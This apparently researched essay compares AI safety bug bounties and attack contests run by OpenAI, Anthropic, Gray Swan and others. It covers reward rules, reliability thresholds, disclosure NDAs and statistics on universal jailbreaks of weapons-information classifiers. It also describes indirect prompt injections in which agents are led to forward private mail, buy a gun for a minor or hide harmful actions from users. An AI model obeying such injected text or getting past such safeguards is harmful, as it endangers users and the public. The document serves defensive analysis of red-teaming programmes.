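SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* lists products covered by the bounty that can act for a user or read the user's data, including the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex, and connectors to other services. The bounty also covers integrations that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. Testers of these integrations must follow the other companies' terms of service, so OpenAI's permission alone may not be enough.

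The maximum reward is $7,500. To earn it, a researcher must report a consistently reproducible, high-severity flaw and include clear recommended fixes.

Jailbreaks are out of scope, as at Google, although OpenAI runs private bounties for some kinds, such as those that extract dangerous biological information. OpenAI's examples of what the public bounty won't pay for are mild: rude language and information that anyone could find with a search engine. The rules are less clear about jailbreaks with worse consequences, so someone who found one would have to ask whether it qualifies. OpenAI first excludes all jailbreaks, then says it may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm if there are specific steps to fix them.

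### How reports move between the two

Staff from both bounties triage reports to the safety programme and may move a report from one bounty to the other. Researchers should report account flaws that let users get around a ban to the safety bounty, and those that give access to features or data without permission to the security bounty. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* puts both kinds under safety, which contradicts OpenAI's announcement and suggests that researchers will sometimes choose the wrong form too.

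If OpenAI made the imaginary email assistant, the missing check on saved drafts would go to the security bounty. The malicious email that makes the assistant forward private messages would go to the safety bounty, and it would meet the threshold because it works six times in ten. The abusive letter would earn nothing from either. It is less clear which bounty would cover CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent, because the US government team combined two conventional software flaws with a hijack.

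When the safety bounty opened, the security bounty's maximum reward was already 13 times as high. A researcher with a chain like CAISI's therefore has reason to emphasise the software flaws, as in Microsoft's bounty. OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which programme's rewards apply after a report moves from one to the other.

### What the bounties have paid

Bugcrowd displays running totals for both programmes, and several articles recorded them. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* gives a figure from 2025. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the latest count for the safety bounty.

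| When | Bounty | Findings rewarded so far | Average payout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Security | 14 | $1,287.50 | Fortune |
| March 2025 | Security | 209 | Not given | eWeek |
| March 2026 | Security | 409 | Not given | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Days after the safety launch | Security | 417 | $590.95 over three months | Quinn |
| Days after the safety launch | Safety | 2 | $500 | Quinn |
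| Later in 2026 | Safety | 6 | $250 over three months | *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |

OpenAI rewarded about nine findings a month in the security bounty's first two years and about 17 a month in the third, after it raised the maximum reward. The higher maximum may have attracted more researchers, but OpenAI also released more products in that time, and better AI tools made flaws easier to find.

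The average payout was less than half the average at launch, although the maximum was five times as high. At 17 findings a month, OpenAI was spending only about $30,000 a quarter on security rewards. A single $100,000 reward would have raised the quarter's average to about $2,000 or more, so it's very unlikely that anyone received one. The advertised maximum is therefore a poor guide to what a researcher can expect to earn.

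The forum post dates the safety bounty to July 2025, eight months before OpenAI announced it. The most likely explanation is an earlier private phase, since OpenAI said in March that it was launching a "public" programme, though its announcement doesn't mention an earlier version. The date could also refer to one of the private biology bounties, or be a mistake. In any case, the public bounty began on 25 March 2026, and the six rewards are a poor measure of what the public could find in a year.

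The average rewards help show how long the public bounty had been open when the post appeared. The post gives $250 as the minimum reward and also as the average over three months, so every reward in that period was the minimum. But the first two rewards averaged $500, so at least one was larger and must have fallen outside the period. Unless OpenAI paid it well before the launch, the post probably dates from late June or later. If so, the public bounty had produced very few rewards, at most six in about three months or more.

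According to the post, the most likely reason for the low number is that OpenAI's products are robust. The post also suggests that too few people may know about the bounty, or that OpenAI may define valid reports narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why. The number of rejected reports would be especially useful. Six rewards from ten reports would suggest that hardly anyone was looking, while six from a thousand would raise questions about the rules or the quality of the reports.

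### The 50% rule

In its announcement, OpenAI requires a hijack to work at least half the time, but the programme's detailed rules seem more flexible. As the forum post quotes them, OpenAI will "accept partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", provided the researcher shows that the result wasn't a fluke. The two are hard to reconcile, so a researcher whose attack works three times in ten can't be sure whether it qualifies.

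A high threshold reduces the work of triage. The table shows how much work it takes to confirm an attack, assuming the tries are independent, and how many people the same attack would harm.

| Success rate | Tries needed for a 95% chance of seeing it work | People harmed if 1,000 are exposed once |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | About 500 |
| 10% | 29 | About 100 |
| 1% | 299 | About 10 |

Each try means opening a fresh session, restoring the test mailbox and checking what the agent did. It is manageable to do this five times for every report, but not 299 times, at least by hand. Google's staff had this problem in the first year of their AI bounty.

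Fixes are also easier to verify when an attack is reliable. Suppose a change to the model halves an attack's success rate. If the attack originally worked 50% of the time, engineers would need about 55 runs before the change and 55 after to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. If it originally worked 10% of the time, they would need about 430 before and 430 after. A company that wants to pay only for problems it can fix therefore has some reason to prefer reports of reliable attacks.

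But an unreliable attack can still do a lot of damage. If 1,000 people each visit a malicious page once and the attack works 10% of the time, it harms about 100 of them. An attacker can also send the same person many emails. With 22 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90.

The 90% figure assumes that the attempts are independent, though the estimate of 100 victims doesn't. If something in a user's settings blocks the attack, it may fail all 22 times. Repeated emails also give the user and the mail provider more chances to notice the attack. Still, an attack with a success rate one-fifth of OpenAI's threshold could be well worth a criminal's time.

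If OpenAI retrains a model and an attack's success rate drops from 60% to 40%, the attack no longer meets the threshold, so researchers would have less reason to report it or look for variants. Yet it would still harm 400 of every 1,000 people exposed. Researchers could try to improve the attack until it qualified, and Chen and colleagues' tests of revised injections suggest that this would often work. In the meantime, OpenAI wouldn't know about the flaw.

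A strict cutoff is also hard to apply fairly with few runs. If a triager runs an attack ten times and requires five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 60% will fail about 17% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time. CAISI's chain gave an attacker control of the agent's computer systems and worked about half the time, so it would fail this check about 38% of the time. It might still qualify for the security bounty because of the software flaws. OpenAI doesn't say in its announcement how many runs count.

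The forum post argues for a much lower threshold, or even a single demonstrated success. One of its arguments, that terrorists would need only one successful jailbreak to get help with a weapon, is a good reason for paying for dangerous jailbreaks, but it doesn't bear on the 50% rule, which concerns hijacked agents. Accepting a single success would also bring back the problem of flukes, since a model might do something strange once for reasons unrelated to the attacker's text.

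A 50% success rate still seems too high a minimum. OpenAI could instead ask for at least three successes in 50 logged runs, each in a fresh session. An attack that works 10% of the time would pass about 89% of the time, while one that works 1% of the time would pass about 1% of the time. The reward could then depend on the success rate, the number of people exposed and the damage.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* describes OpenAI's Defense Factory, where engineers use the company's models to reproduce vulnerabilities and test fixes. If the same tools can replay hijacks, they would reduce the work of triage, making it a weaker reason for the threshold than it would be at a smaller company.

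### Which flaws get a public identifier

OpenAI can assign CVEs, the public identifiers for security vulnerabilities, to flaws in its own products. Its policy, published on 20 November 2025, excludes problems with a model's behaviour or content, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses. It directs people to report these through other channels (OpenAI, 2025).

A hijacked agent is harder to classify. The policy covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality of data, which would include a flaw that lets an attacker steal someone's mail. But OpenAI generally doesn't assign CVEs to flaws on its own servers. It assigns them mainly for software it distributes, and only when the flaw is important and exploitable. The same flaw could therefore get a CVE in a desktop app but probably not in a web-based agent.

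When OpenAI fixes a flaw on its own servers, users need a CVE less because they have nothing to install. But Microsoft assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, which it also fixed on its own servers, and this let outsiders compare Microsoft's severity score with NVD's. Without such records, it is harder to find out how often OpenAI's agents have had serious flaws or whether an old flaw has returned.

OpenAI asks researchers to keep the details of a flaw private until a fix or sufficient mitigation is in place. It says it will then work out a disclosure timeline with the researcher. It also says it will credit researchers who want it. A researcher can publish an account of a server flaw this way, but there will be no CVE to help readers find it.

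### The higher rewards of November 2026

On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised its security rewards. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in ChatGPT, Codex or the API platform, which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models, can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. The limit for exceptional findings remains $100,000 before bonuses, which can raise the total to about $172,000.

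Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the example behind that figure. OpenAI multiplies the base by 1.30 for a flaw in a recent feature and by 1.15 for a high-quality report, then adds a loyalty bonus for regular contributors. The stated total of $171,925 implies that the highest loyalty bonus is another 15%:

$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

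The same multipliers turn $30,000 into $51,577.50. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports the same amount in another of OpenAI's examples, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The earlier reward for that flaw was $6,500. Both examples are illustrations, not actual payments. A newcomer who wrote an equally good report about a similar flaw in an older feature would get $34,500, more than five times the earlier reward.

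OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward and promised to make up the difference for rewards from the previous 30 days, so researchers who had just reported a flaw would not lose money by not waiting. Punto Informatico notes that Parameter Labs had received only $5,000 for a flaw that exposed private chats. That looks low next to the $100,000 available for an exceptional flaw, but the severity may have depended on how hard the chats were to reach.

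The increases apply to the security bounty, and Help Net Security mentions no change to the safety bounty. If the safety bounty's maximum is still $7,500, a researcher who reports that a hijacked agent can send a victim's private mail to a stranger can earn at most a quarter of the base reward for the most valuable critical flaws. Google offers up to $15,000, before multipliers, for reports of similar theft in its main products. Researchers who can attack both software and models will probably spend their time on OpenAI's software.

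### Cathedral Systems

On the day of the increase, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security startup Cathedral Systems would join its next internal security sprint, a short period when staff focus on finding and fixing flaws. A quarter of OpenAI's product engineers took part in the previous sprint, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence*. They used Codex to investigate findings, reproduce vulnerabilities in isolated environments and prepare patches for review.

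Cathedral's founders include former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. The company had recently drawn attention for a bug bounty in which it broke into some of Anthropic's internal systems through other companies' software. KultureGeek's *OpenAI s'allie à d'anciens cyber-agents du DOGE pour renforcer sa sécurité* reports that Cathedral reached commercial, human resources and IT systems. Anthropic said the break-in had not compromised conversations with its Claude models, its source code or its models' parameters.

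Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's own teams and use OpenAI's models to attack its defences. Working together should make it easier to explain flaws to the engineers who can fix them, and to retest them straight away. But if both groups rely on the same models, they may overlook the same flaws. Cathedral's contribution will depend partly on whether its researchers try attacks that neither OpenAI's staff nor its models would have suggested. Volný's *Hackeři získávají nebezpečnou výhodu. Podle OpenAI klasické zabezpečení nestačí* (2026) noted that in early November the sprint was still in preparation and OpenAI had published no results.

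## Anthropic's bounty for defeating safety classifiers

Google and OpenAI exclude ordinary jailbreaks from their public bounties, partly because a forbidden answer in the user's own chat is hard to rate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays for universal jailbreaks that defeat its classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In some rounds nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that result is easy to overinterpret.

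### A fixed set of forbidden questions

The classifiers are language models that check what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and stop exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what is permitted, such as chemistry homework, and what is forbidden, such as making chemical weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains why Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks. Someone without scientific training who wanted to build such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions and couldn't tell whether the answers were right, so one forbidden answer would be of limited use. A universal jailbreak would in effect give that person a model with no safeguards.

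Participants receive a fixed set of forbidden questions, ten in the first test and eight in later ones. Anthropic asks a model without safeguards the same questions and lists the details that recur in its answers. A grading model then counts how many of those details appear in each answer a participant obtains. An answer passes if it scores at least half the average for the unguarded model's answers. A jailbreak normally counts as universal only if it produces a passing answer to every question.

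Under this rule, triagers avoid most arguments about what counts as a bug. They still have to decide whether two jailbreaks use the same technique, because Anthropic pays only for novel ones.

### The prototype test

In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced a bounty of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of a safeguard the company had not yet released. About 800 people applied through HackerOne, and Anthropic invited 405 of them, chosen for their experience, available time and ethical judgement. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times.

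Over two months, these 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours attacking the prototype, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers based the estimate on usage logs and participants' self-reported hours, so it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and the most successful participant passed on six across all their reports. Partial successes still earned money, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total. The researchers believe the best reports mainly exploited the grading rule, earning points for answers that would have been much less useful than their scores suggested.

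One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to the software around the classifiers, which let up to 128 more tokens (fragments of words) reach the user after a classifier had flagged an answer. They didn't count it, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a company deciding whether its product is safe should, because the user would still have received the text. Anthropic later accepted this in principle, writing in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that it treats jailbreaks caused by infrastructure failures as legitimate vulnerabilities.

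The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have released it in that form.

The benefit of blocking universal jailbreaks depends heavily on how much the attacker already knows. Sharma and colleagues offer a simplified model of a process with many steps, in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, a figure based on their best participant. If the attacker needs detailed answers at ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. But if the attacker already knows how to do seven of the steps, the chance of getting the other three answers is 0.6^3, or about 22%.

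### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. The test had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model over a combined total of roughly 3,700 hours. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

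Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four individuals or teams did in the last two days. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, working together, used what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Hunter Senft-Grupp's was borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions. Valen Tagliabue, the first to finish, and Andres Aldana used several separate jailbreaks rather than a universal one, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000, including $25,000 for the two who had won neither of the advertised prizes.

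The safeguard therefore failed once, twice or four times, depending on how failure is defined. A single technique that works on all eight questions is more dangerous to publish, because unskilled people can reuse it. But the number of techniques doesn't matter to someone who only wants the eight answers.

Anthropic's safeguards report describes the 339 people as those who got past the classifiers on the first question. The figure excludes anyone who tried and failed at that stage, so the success rate among all who tried must have been lower than four in 339.

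Participants who passed all eight questions needed at least 33 hours each by Anthropic's estimate, and 50 on average. After passing seven, they spent at least three more hours on the last. Anthropic also argues that successful jailbreaks produce worse answers than an unguarded model. On average, the jailbroken answers scored lower on seven of the questions but slightly higher on the other, 4.8 points against 4.4. Participants had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed, as Anthropic acknowledges, so the scores don't show how much detail they could have obtained.

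The automated grader made mistakes too. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic found that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Most affected participants resubmitted. Anthropic regraded the work of the two who had stopped at the last question, and evidently neither had passed.

In some ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. The grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, whereas a criminal would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in response to a real attack.

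### What it means when nobody succeeds

None of the 183 active participants in the prototype test found a universal jailbreak, leaving aside the software error. If each had the same, independent chance of finding one, the formula for an attack that fails on every run of a penetration test gives a 95% upper bound on that chance of about 1.6%, since (1 − 0.016)^183 ≈ 0.05. At that bound, about 16 of every 1,000 similar people would succeed.

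However, the participants ranged from newcomers to experienced contractors and university professors. Suppose that only five had the skills to succeed, and that each had a 30% chance. All five would fail about 17% of the time, so the test could easily have missed the fact that experts can often defeat the safeguard. With no successes among five people, the upper bound on that group's success rate is about 45%. Adding 178 newcomers makes the average look much better but provides no information about the experts.

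The participants' results were also probably not independent. People who jailbreak models learn from the same public examples, and some participants used other language models to develop their attacks. If they all overlooked the same approach, the formula overstates how much evidence the 183 failures provide.

The bound also applies only to people who make a similar effort. By the central estimate, participants spent an average of about 26 hours each, less than the quickest finisher in the public demonstration, so many may have stopped too early. The pay was also modest, at about $20 per hour, excluding nearly $3,000 for filling in surveys.

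For public safety, the chance that anyone defeats the classifiers may matter more than any one person's chance, because one successful person can publish the technique. If 5,000 people each had an independent 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be more than 99%.

The low success rate in the public demonstration, about 0.3% if one of the 339 people is counted as succeeding and about 1.2% if four are, doesn't confirm the bound. Even a demonstration with no winners would not have confirmed it, because Anthropic had changed the classifiers, the questions, the feedback and the way it admitted people, so the two tests measured different things. The prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic, and a safeguard that strict should be harder to defeat. Before the demonstration, Anthropic had developed an updated version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage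 points. The universal jailbreak found in the demonstration therefore doesn't show that the prototype had the same weakness.

### The bounty as an alarm

In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) opened another private round, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The round ended on 18 May, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a programme for its new model, Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks that people had found on social media or public forums, if they concerned biological threats.

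By then, the bounty had become part of Anthropic's argument that it could safely release a more capable model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for developing and releasing models, required protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons of mass destruction. The safeguards report explains why Anthropic thought it had met this standard.

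Anthropic assumes in its report that a dangerous attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that it discovers and blocks quickly would do limited damage. It doesn't claim that the classifiers are impossible to defeat. The bounty gives people who find jailbreaks a reason to report them instead of selling or posting them, and it gives Anthropic real attacks for testing its slower monitoring systems. By the time of the report, the bounty and other testing had revealed several methods that could extract dangerous information, usually in a much degraded form, and Anthropic said it had remedies for all of them.

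Anthropic expects that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks will be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Meeting that expectation requires fast repairs. In one experiment, the company trained a classifier on variations of attacks from the first half of its earlier test, and the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took less than an hour, and evaluation took another hour or two. The new classifier also blocked 21.5% of the harmless questions in a set of biology problems, up from 17.9%.

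Deployment can add days, and Anthropic writes that adjusting the classifiers can often take one to ten days in total. A jailbreak that stayed public for ten days would use up the allowance for the next 50 to 100 days. Attacks that need a new kind of defence could take weeks or months to fix.

The argument also depends on the reward being large enough. In May 2025 rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that a skilled researcher who needed 50 hours to find a top-rated jailbreak would earn $520 an hour. That hourly figure doesn't account for researchers who spend 50 hours and find nothing. Anthropic planned to watch for black-market sales of jailbreaks and count the bounty's active participants, so that it could raise the reward if criminals were paying more or too few people were looking. These measures are a better check on the bounty than the number of rewards, which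 is as ambiguous here as in OpenAI's safety bounty.

### Results for the next generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) compares four versions of the safeguard. The first, the old version, checks questions and answers separately. The second, its replacement, reads them together. The third reduces computation by using a small classifier to decide which exchanges need a closer look. The fourth, intended for everyday use, does that first check with even less computation by examining Claude's internal activity as it writes.

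The researchers call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it passes on more than five of the eight questions.

| Version | Queries by participants | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that passed on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Questions and answers together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Everyday use | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

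Cunningham and colleagues note that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in more than half a million queries, so the bounty result is misleading by itself. In its shorter public account, Anthropic reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the everyday version but leaves out the experts' success against the version before it.

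There is also less evidence about the everyday version. At the old version's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none if they occur at random. They would also produce an average of 1.1 attacks that passed on all eight questions, with about a 32% chance of none, so Anthropic could have reported no universal jailbreak even without any improvement. These figures are rough because they assume that every query has an equal and independent chance of success. The new version may well be stronger, but the absence of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence for that.

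For the last two versions, Anthropic also replaced four of the bounty's eight questions and gave participants the old questions with their grading rubrics. It raised the maximum reward to $35,000, added a bonus for more detailed answers and cut the rewards for attacks that passed on fewer questions. The higher maximum should have encouraged people to look for universal jailbreaks, but the lower partial rewards may have discouraged them from reporting anything less. These effects can't be separated from the effects of changes in the safeguard.

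The everyday version is practical to use, unlike the prototype, so testing it is more useful than a better result on the prototype would be. It refused 0.05% of queries when Anthropic ran it alongside live traffic for a month, and it adds about 1% to computing costs.

### Current rules and OpenAI's biology bounty

The bounty now runs all year. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated 16 March, sets the rules. Researchers apply through a form, and Anthropic gives those it accepts the test questions, which concern biological threats, and free access to a copy of the latest model and classifiers. It pays up to $35,000 for each novel universal jailbreak, depending on detail and accuracy, and makes the final decision. Researchers report conventional flaws, such as SQL injection, through a separate channel.

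Every participant signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). They may say that the programme exists and that they take part in it, but they need permission to reveal the questions, details of the safeguards or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed.

OpenAI's private biology bounty is similar. It started with *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), a ten-level challenge for ChatGPT Agent that opened for applications in July. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten questions answered, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. In April 2026 OpenAI opened a five-question round for GPT-5.5, which *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) limited to the desktop version of Codex.

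OpenAI (2026) made the bounty permanent on 9 July 2026 and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. GPT-5.6 became the main target, and testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July. OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial successes. Applicants need a ChatGPT account and must sign an NDA.

OpenAI's top reward is now $15,000 higher than Anthropic's, but the conditions differ. In the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds, a single prompt had to get the model to answer every question from a new chat without setting off moderation. A technique that needed small changes for each question could have failed this test and still been useful to an attacker. Those rounds also paid the full amount only to the first person to succeed, so others had less reason to continue after someone won. Anthropic currently offers a reward for each novel jailbreak.

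OpenAI's July announcement gives no results from the earlier rounds, not even the number of participants. Outsiders therefore have less information than they do from Anthropic, whose results let them work out how weak some of the evidence is.

### Principles from NCSC and UK AISI

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI examined these programmes in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Rowe's *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* reports that the two bodies distinguish between safeguard bypass bounty programmes and safeguard bypass disclosure programmes, the equivalents of paid and unpaid arrangements in conventional security.

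Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises their advice, which is mostly familiar from ordinary bug bounties. A developer should define the scope clearly enough for participants to know what counts as success. It should review the safeguard internally and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders. Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example with a unique identifier for each exchange and tools for copying and sharing it. Before any of this, the developer needs mature processes for managing security and handling reports, because triage can take a lot of work.

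Anthropic followed the advice on scope well by fixing the questions and the grading rule. It followed the advice on internal review less well in the prototype test, where outsiders found that text continued to appear after a classifier had flagged it. A simple test of the whole system might have caught this. Cunningham and colleagues have since recommended testing the complete system thoroughly, because they found that ordinary software bugs can act as jailbreaks.

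NCSC and UK AISI also warn that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They leave several questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, how developers should cooperate on attacks that work against several models, and how public the programmes should be.

### Secrecy and outside scrutiny

There are good reasons to keep parts of these bounties private. A universal jailbreak posted before it is fixed could help people obtain dangerous instructions, and it may still work on other companies' models after the fix. An attacker might learn what to ask from a list of forbidden questions. Publishing the list would also let the developer or its competitors train safeguards to block those questions without protecting against similar ones. Vetting participants keeps some dangerous people away from the questions and leaves staff with fewer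 reports to answer.

None of this obviously justifies silence about a flaw after the developer has fixed it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) criticise both companies for NDAs that can last indefinitely. They add that a researcher whose jailbreak also works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for OpenAI and other developers. FAR.AI might gain from more demand for outside testing, but it depends on good relations with the companies he criticises.

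They also object that the companies grade the reports themselves, using rubrics that outsiders can't see, and have a reason to play down successful attacks. In the public demonstration, for example, Anthropic decided which of the four successes were universal, and only it had all the evidence. The complaint about hidden rubrics applies less to the bounty, since Cunningham and colleagues report giving participants sample rubrics. But a participant who disagrees with a grade can't show the jailbreak to anyone else without permission.

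Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a researcher who isn't accepted into a bounty program, or won't sign its NDA, has no safe way to report a jailbreak for biological or chemical weapons. Their claim is somewhat too strong in Anthropic's case. In 2024 the company gave an email address for reports of safety problems, and it now accepts reports of jailbreaks that are already public. Neither arrangement promises payment or a right to publish.

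Anthropic runs a more open programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It is unpaid, and anyone can use it without an NDA. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and may report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the company was more open here because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly suspended access to the model. A flaw in biological safeguards could do more lasting damage if its details leaked, which is a reason for stricter rules about prompts and answers, but not much of a reason to hide how many flaws researchers found or how long the repairs took.

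Anthropic, like OpenAI, has given the UK AI Security Institute nonpublic tools and details of its safeguards, which allows some scrutiny without publishing jailbreaks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs should cover harmful answers and full prompts, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set delay. They also propose publishing the severity rubric, allowing appeals to an independent expert, and letting researchers inform governments and other affected developers. These changes would keep the most dangerous material private, but general descriptions could still give attackers ideas, so an expert might need to check them first.

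For each round, a company could also safely publish the number of active participants and their hours, the version of the safeguard, how many reports it accepted and rejected, and the best partial result. It should also include any successful attacks by people outside the bounty. Anthropic already publishes much of this in its research papers, but it chooses what to include and when. If it had left out one footnote about outside experts, readers could not have known that its two-stage safeguard had failed.

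## Public attack contests compared with automated tests

Experts with automated tools broke an Anthropic safeguard that bounty participants had attacked without success. A company that can buy such tools may wonder whether it still needs to pay bounty participants. In 2025 experiments, people found many attacks that fixed tests missed. By 2026, automated attackers seemed to have caught up with people at the usual contest task of writing malicious text for a place the organisers have chosen.

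### Gray Swan's two contests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for security flaws, ran a public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its design. The UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored the contest, which offered $171,800 in prizes. Participants attacked anonymous agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one scenario, they tried to make a shopping assistant buy a gun for a user identified to it as 14 years old.

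Participants could argue with an agent directly, which is closer to a jailbreak, or plant text in something the agent would read. An AI judge assessed each submission, and experts from the UK and US government institutes reviewed appeals. People presumably appealed mostly when the judge had rejected their attack, so the reviews probably caught more successful attacks that the judge had wrongly rejected than failed attacks that it had wrongly accepted.

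Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. All the models failed repeatedly, and Gray Swan gives success rates from 1.47% to 6.49% depending on the model. The paper reports that indirect attacks succeeded far more often than direct ones, at 27.1% compared with 5.7%. Those two rates must leave out many of the attempts, since together they average 12.7%, well above the overall 3.4%.

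Gray Swan then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that participants had never attacked. A single attack per scenario worked in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly every scenario. Attacks that had beaten the more resistant models were the most likely to work on other models. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, says 15% to 50% of attacks transfer between models. A company can therefore be vulnerable to an attack developed against a competitor's product.

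A follow-up contest in late 2025 covered only indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people competed for $40,000 and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack normally succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a model scored the answer.

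In total, 8,648 attacks succeeded. Attacks had the lowest success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and the highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). The attacks that worked on Opus worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus. People who attack a hard target therefore seem to find fewer successful attacks, but ones that work on more models.

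Neither contest set an automated attacker the same task, so they can't show whether a crowd finds what automation misses.

### Fixed attacks, automated search and a paid crowd

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared a public attack contest with automated tests. It covered 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. It tested the defences of AI agents with three methods. The first replayed a standard attack text. The second was an automated search of up to 800 queries per scenario, in which a language model rewrote the most promising attacks after seeing how the target responded. The third was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

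The table below shows results for three of the defences. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it from instructions. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model tries to use the same tools again.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro: search | GPT-5 Mini: fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini: search | Successful human attacks, all models |
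|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | Not given |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% | 265 |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% | 178 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% | 69 |

The human figures are counts, so they can't be compared with the percentages. The clearest result is for GPT-5 Mini without any added defence, where the fixed attack never worked but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they let an attacker revise its injections.

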